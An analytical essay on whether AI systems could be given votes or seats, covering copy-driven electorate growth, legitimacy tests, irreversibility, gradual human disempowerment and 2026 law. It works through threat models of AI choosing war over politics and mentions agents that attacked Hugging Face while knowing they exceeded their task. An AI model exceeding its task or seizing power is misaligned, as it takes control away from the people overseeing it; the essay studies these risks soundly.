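Giving AIs citizenship would create a problem that no human electorate has had, because AI voters could copy themselves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a population of digital minds could therefore change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does over centuries.

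Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and 10 million AI instances, meaning separately running copies of an AI model. The number of humans stays the same, while the number of instances grows tenfold each year. All the instances are copies of 20 models.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI instances | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| AI share with one vote per instance | 9.1% | 50% | 90.9% |
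| AI share with one vote per model | 0.00002% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| AI share with a tenth of the seats reserved | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If each AI instance had one vote, AI systems would go from a small minority to half the electorate in a year. Less than four months later, they would reach two-thirds, enough to amend many constitutions. A shortage of chips might stop the growth before then, but elections would still depend on who could afford the most chips.

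Far fewer copies could decide a close election. If 51 million humans favor one candidate and 49 million favor the other, just over 2 million extra votes would change the winner. If running a copy long enough to register and vote cost $10, someone could buy the election for about $20 million.

A minimum voting age wouldn't solve this. If the law counted calendar years, AI systems would have to wait 18 years to vote, and few stay in service that long. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, and they argue that the length of a mind's life should be measured by the time it experiences. If the law counted experienced time, an AI running at 1,000 times human speed would turn 18 in less than a week.

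It is also unclear what should count as one voter. An instance may exist only for a single conversation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, doubt that something lasting a few minutes could be a person, because the abilities that matter for personhood are ones people exercise over a whole life.

Giving one vote to each model instead of each instance stops the growth but leaves AI systems with 20 votes among 100 million, so they would have no reason to prefer elections to fighting. The rule is also easy to get around, because developers can cheaply make a new version of a model by training an existing one a little further. If they registered 50 million versions, AI would have a third of the votes.

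Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an AI that copies itself might have to share its vote with the copies. If an AI made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote, so a population of AIs with 10 million votes would still have 10 million after copying. This removes the political reason for copying, but a company could still train entirely new systems, and each of these would need a vote from somewhere. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production. They would also allow limits on the political power of illegally made copies, even if those copies mattered morally as much as anyone else.

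That seems harsh, since the copies didn't choose how they came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom test the rule by asking whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, they would probably not let elections go to whoever could afford the most duplicates.

Sebo thinks that whether each copy of an AI should get a vote depends on what voting is for. If an election is a way to collect different perspectives on what is true, a million copies that reason identically add almost nothing to the first. If it is a way to add up preferences, each copy has a preference and should count. Most democracies have never had to choose between these views, because no two human voters are identical.

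Reserving a tenth of the seats for AI avoids having to decide what counts as a voter. But by the end of the second year, each AI instance's vote would carry about a ninetieth of the weight of a human's, and AI systems that did much of the country's work might resent it, as Lebanon's Shiites came to resent a fixed division of power. A fixed share of seats also doesn't guarantee a fixed share of influence. Suppose two human parties hold 46 and 44 seats in a 100-seat parliament, and AI members hold the other 10. Any two of the three groups can form a majority, so the AI members have as much bargaining power as either human party if they vote together. They would have none if one human party held 51 seats. Humans could limit the AI members' influence by letting them vote only on laws that concern AI, but that might be most laws in an economy that ran on AI.

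### Who belongs in the electorate?

Rules about copies limit how many votes AI systems have, but they don't settle whether AI should have a vote at all. Political philosophers mostly use two tests to decide who belongs in an electorate, and both give strange results for AI.

One test for who should have a vote includes everyone whose interests a decision affects. Most supporters of this test seem to mean psychological interests, such as an interest in not suffering, so a law on data centers would affect the interests of the AI systems that run in them only if those systems were conscious. AI systems do pursue goals that a law can frustrate, but viruses also have goals in that thin sense, so having such goals is not enough to justify a vote. The test would also include young children and many animals, because they have psychological interests. Excluding them from voting takes a second requirement,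 that voters be able to act politically, meaning that they can understand a choice and make it deliberately.

The other test includes everyone subject to the law. In its simplest version, this means everyone the law treats as a legal person, and legislators can give that status to almost anything, as New Zealand's did with the Whanganui River. The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would therefore also give AI systems a claim to vote, though that is not the proposal's purpose.

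A stricter version requires voters to be able to obey the law. The strictest also requires them to be able to see the law as legitimate, so that they could obey it because it is the law and not only because they fear punishment. An observer would find it hard to tell these motives apart. Understanding a rule is not enough to make an agent follow it, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that they were exceeding their task and carried on.

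Corporations show that a legal person can have many rights without a vote. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) gives a practical reason for this: a vote for each corporation would be an extra vote for whoever controls it. Someone who controlled 1,000 companies would have 1,001 votes. The same objection applies to any AI whose owner can retrain it to share the owner's opinions.

Training an AI to have no opinions may also wrong the AI itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary AI, Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. The company that made Emma gives it no vote or property and doesn't let it develop political views, for fear of annoying customers. This plausibly wrongs Emma, because an AI with such a mind has a strong interest in the rules it lives under. A vote alone would not fix this, because Emma would first need the freedom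 to form views its developer disliked.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI could be a person without being able to feel anything. They start from John Rawls's view that anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life is a full member of society. They think an AI could have both, although no current system does and developers would probably have to build these abilities in deliberately. They would still not give such an AI the same rights as humans, because it would differ too much from people in what makes it the same individual over time, what it needs to survive and why it cooperates.

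In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks whether AI might do some of a voter's work better than people, for example by processing more information or representing future generations. That seems a better argument for letting AI advise voters than for letting it vote, since people don't lose their votes for being badly informed. Lebrun also considers objections, including that AI voters could be manipulated and that citizens must be able to revoke power they have given away.

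None of these tests is about preventing war. Whether an AI deserves a vote is a separate question from whether it poses a threat. An AI with a real sense of justice would pass Rawls's test, but it would probably keep fair agreements anyway. An AI that would break any agreement once it was strong enough would fail, though it is the kind of AI that Goldstein hopes to keep at peace. Shulman and Bostrom describe a view on which a group's claims depend on its bargaining power, but warn that this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Anyone who would give AI votes for the sake of safety has to accept, to some extent, that bargaining power can justify a political claim.

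People may never agree on whether an AI is conscious. Bales and Gabriel (2026), in *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement*, hope that through public deliberation people can find policies they accept for different reasons, or compromises that give every side something. They admit that deliberation is slow. In the example above, the number of AI instances would grow from 10 million to a billion during a two-year debate.

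### A vote without a right to multiply

Salib and Goldstein are more cautious about political rights than Goldstein is in his own paper. They say their framework makes no strong prediction about whether AI should have these rights, and they give two ways to look at the question.

If politics is mainly a contest over public money, giving AI a vote means promising it part of the budget. Humans would be tempted to break that promise, just as they would be tempted to break a law against deleting AI systems. Even if humans kept the promise, a rough calculation suggests that the vote wouldn't be worth much to a powerful AI. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, and the winner takes the rest. Its expected gain from fighting is 32 percent of the original resources. If the government spends 40 percent of national income and divides it in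 proportion to seats, an AI with a tenth of the seats gets only 4 percent of national income. It would need 80 percent of the seats to match its expected gain from war.

If politics is mainly about making the rules, AIs could also use the vote to protect their property from ruinous taxes, though Salib and Goldstein think AI property rights could survive without the vote.

Their caution doesn't quite contradict Goldstein's earlier proposal, because he relies on the finding that democracies rarely fight each other, which their model doesn't use. But the joint paper weakens his case by suggesting that property and contracts can achieve most of the reduction in the risk of war without AI systems having a vote.

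Salib and Goldstein are much firmer about reproduction. The Supreme Court has called it "one of the basic civil rights of man", but they would refuse AI an unsupervised right to it, because an AI that could easily coordinate with a vast number of its own copies might no longer have enough reason to keep trading peacefully. If this restriction were combined with Goldstein's proposal, AI citizens would lack a right that human citizens have. The restriction seems necessary, since one vote per citizen could not survive without it, but AI systems would have a reason to vote against it, and an AI party might well make lifting it their first bill.

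### What humans could not easily take back

AI suffrage would be harder to end than most policies, because AI members of parliament would take part in the decision. Suppose they hold a tenth of the seats, all vote to keep them, and a constitutional change needs two-thirds of the whole parliament. About 74 percent of the human members would then have to support taking the seats away. If AI members held just over a third of the seats, they could block the change alone. Some human members would also have reason to refuse, because they would owe their majority to AI support.

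A sunset clause, under which AI seats lapse after ten years unless parliament renews them, would protect humans if granting the seats proved to be a mistake. But it would also make the seats less useful for keeping the peace. A vote is supposed to reassure AI systems that humans will still respect their interests later, and a vote that humans can cancel gives little assurance. Both sides would be worse off if the renewal date became a deadline for an attack.

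Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the parties could enforce a lasting agreement without relying on goodwill by building a "treaty bot", an AI whose purpose is to uphold the treaty. The less capable side, presumably humans, might design it and the more capable side inspect it, so that the more capable side had no chance to hide a flaw in the design. The bot could be the outside enforcer that a deal between AI and all of humanity otherwise lacks, but only if humans could build a system that was both trustworthy and strong enough to restrain the AI. To do that, they would already need to have solved much of the problem that makes AI dangerous.

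Humans could also lose income. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that goes equally to humans and digital minds. If a government has $1 trillion a year to distribute, each of 100 million humans gets $10,000. Adding 10 million AI instances lowers the payment to about $9,090. If the number of instances then grows tenfold each year, the payment falls to $5,000 after one year and about $910 after two. That might be plenty for an AI that needs only a little electricity, but a person can't live on it. If every instance had a vote, AI voters could by then decide how the money was divided.

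Shulman and Bostrom think humans and digital minds could both still do very well. If AI made the world rich enough, 0.01 percent of all resources might give humans most of what they could want. The difficulty is making sure humans keep that share. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to protect human rights and property. This would make letting AI vote much safer, but it depends on giving AI the right goals, which Goldstein hoped his institutions would make unnecessary.

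AI can also affect elections without voting. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had American voters talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might need AI "guardians" to screen what they hear from very persuasive systems, though the guardians would have considerable influence themselves. Refusing AI the vote would not prevent this kind of persuasion, but granting it would give AI systems another reason to persuade, because they would have their own candidates and laws to promote.

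### Losing influence without a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI attacking them or even planning to. Economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. Each step could be legal and even popular, and a company that refused to use cheaper AI workers would lose business to one that used them.

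The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI would have more money to lobby for rules that favor it, and those rules would help AI replace more workers. Suppose people pay 80 percent of a government's taxes today, and companies run by AI pay 80 percent in twenty years. People would still have all the votes. But when their votes were ignored, people have often relied on general strikes or refused to pay taxes, and these would no longer put much pressure on the government.

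This is a serious objection to political participation for AI, because a peaceful transfer of seats could speed up the process. It applies equally to relying on a ban, because parliament could stay entirely human while its members depended on AI to draft laws, judge evidence and tell them what voters wanted. Even small errors by AI delegates like those in *One Person, One Bot* could matter. If 100 million delegates ran on the same model and it misread 2 percent of their owners in the same direction, 2 million votes would move from one side to the other, changing the margin by 4 points. This could happen without any AI seeking power, and the owners might never notice.

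Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence humans still have and limiting AI's role where necessary, possibly by restricting its ownership of assets. This conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI own property so that it has something to lose. The choice depends partly on whether war or the loss of human influence comes first. Letting AI own property is worth the risk if AI systems are likely to fight soon unless they have a stake in peace. But if they are likely to remain obedient while they replace people, giving them property and votes would speed up the loss of human influence without improving safety.

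### Law and public opinion in 2026

No country lets AI vote. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but this was mainly a publicity gesture. That year the European Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission didn't take up the idea.

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny AI legal personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing a company. Laws like these would block Salib and Goldstein's proposal as well as Goldstein's own, but they are ordinary statutes that a later legislature could repeal.

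Official titles for AI can be misleading. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would help keep corruption out of public contracts. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. Despite its title, Diella is a tool of the government and doesn't represent AI systems or hold power on their behalf. A month later Rama joked that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning one AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. Unlike a human minister, an AI system can be copied to serve every member of a parliamentary party.

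Public opinion is less uniform than the state laws suggest. In a 2023 survey of American adults by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69 percent supported a ban on creating it. Experts surveyed by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad (2025) expected that within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would want to protect them from harm and about a third would want to give them wider civil rights. Neither result shows that people support votes for AI today, and people who would rather not create sentient AI are unlikely to reserve seats for it. Opposition may soften as people get used to living with AI, but by then humans may have less power to decide how AI takes part in politics.
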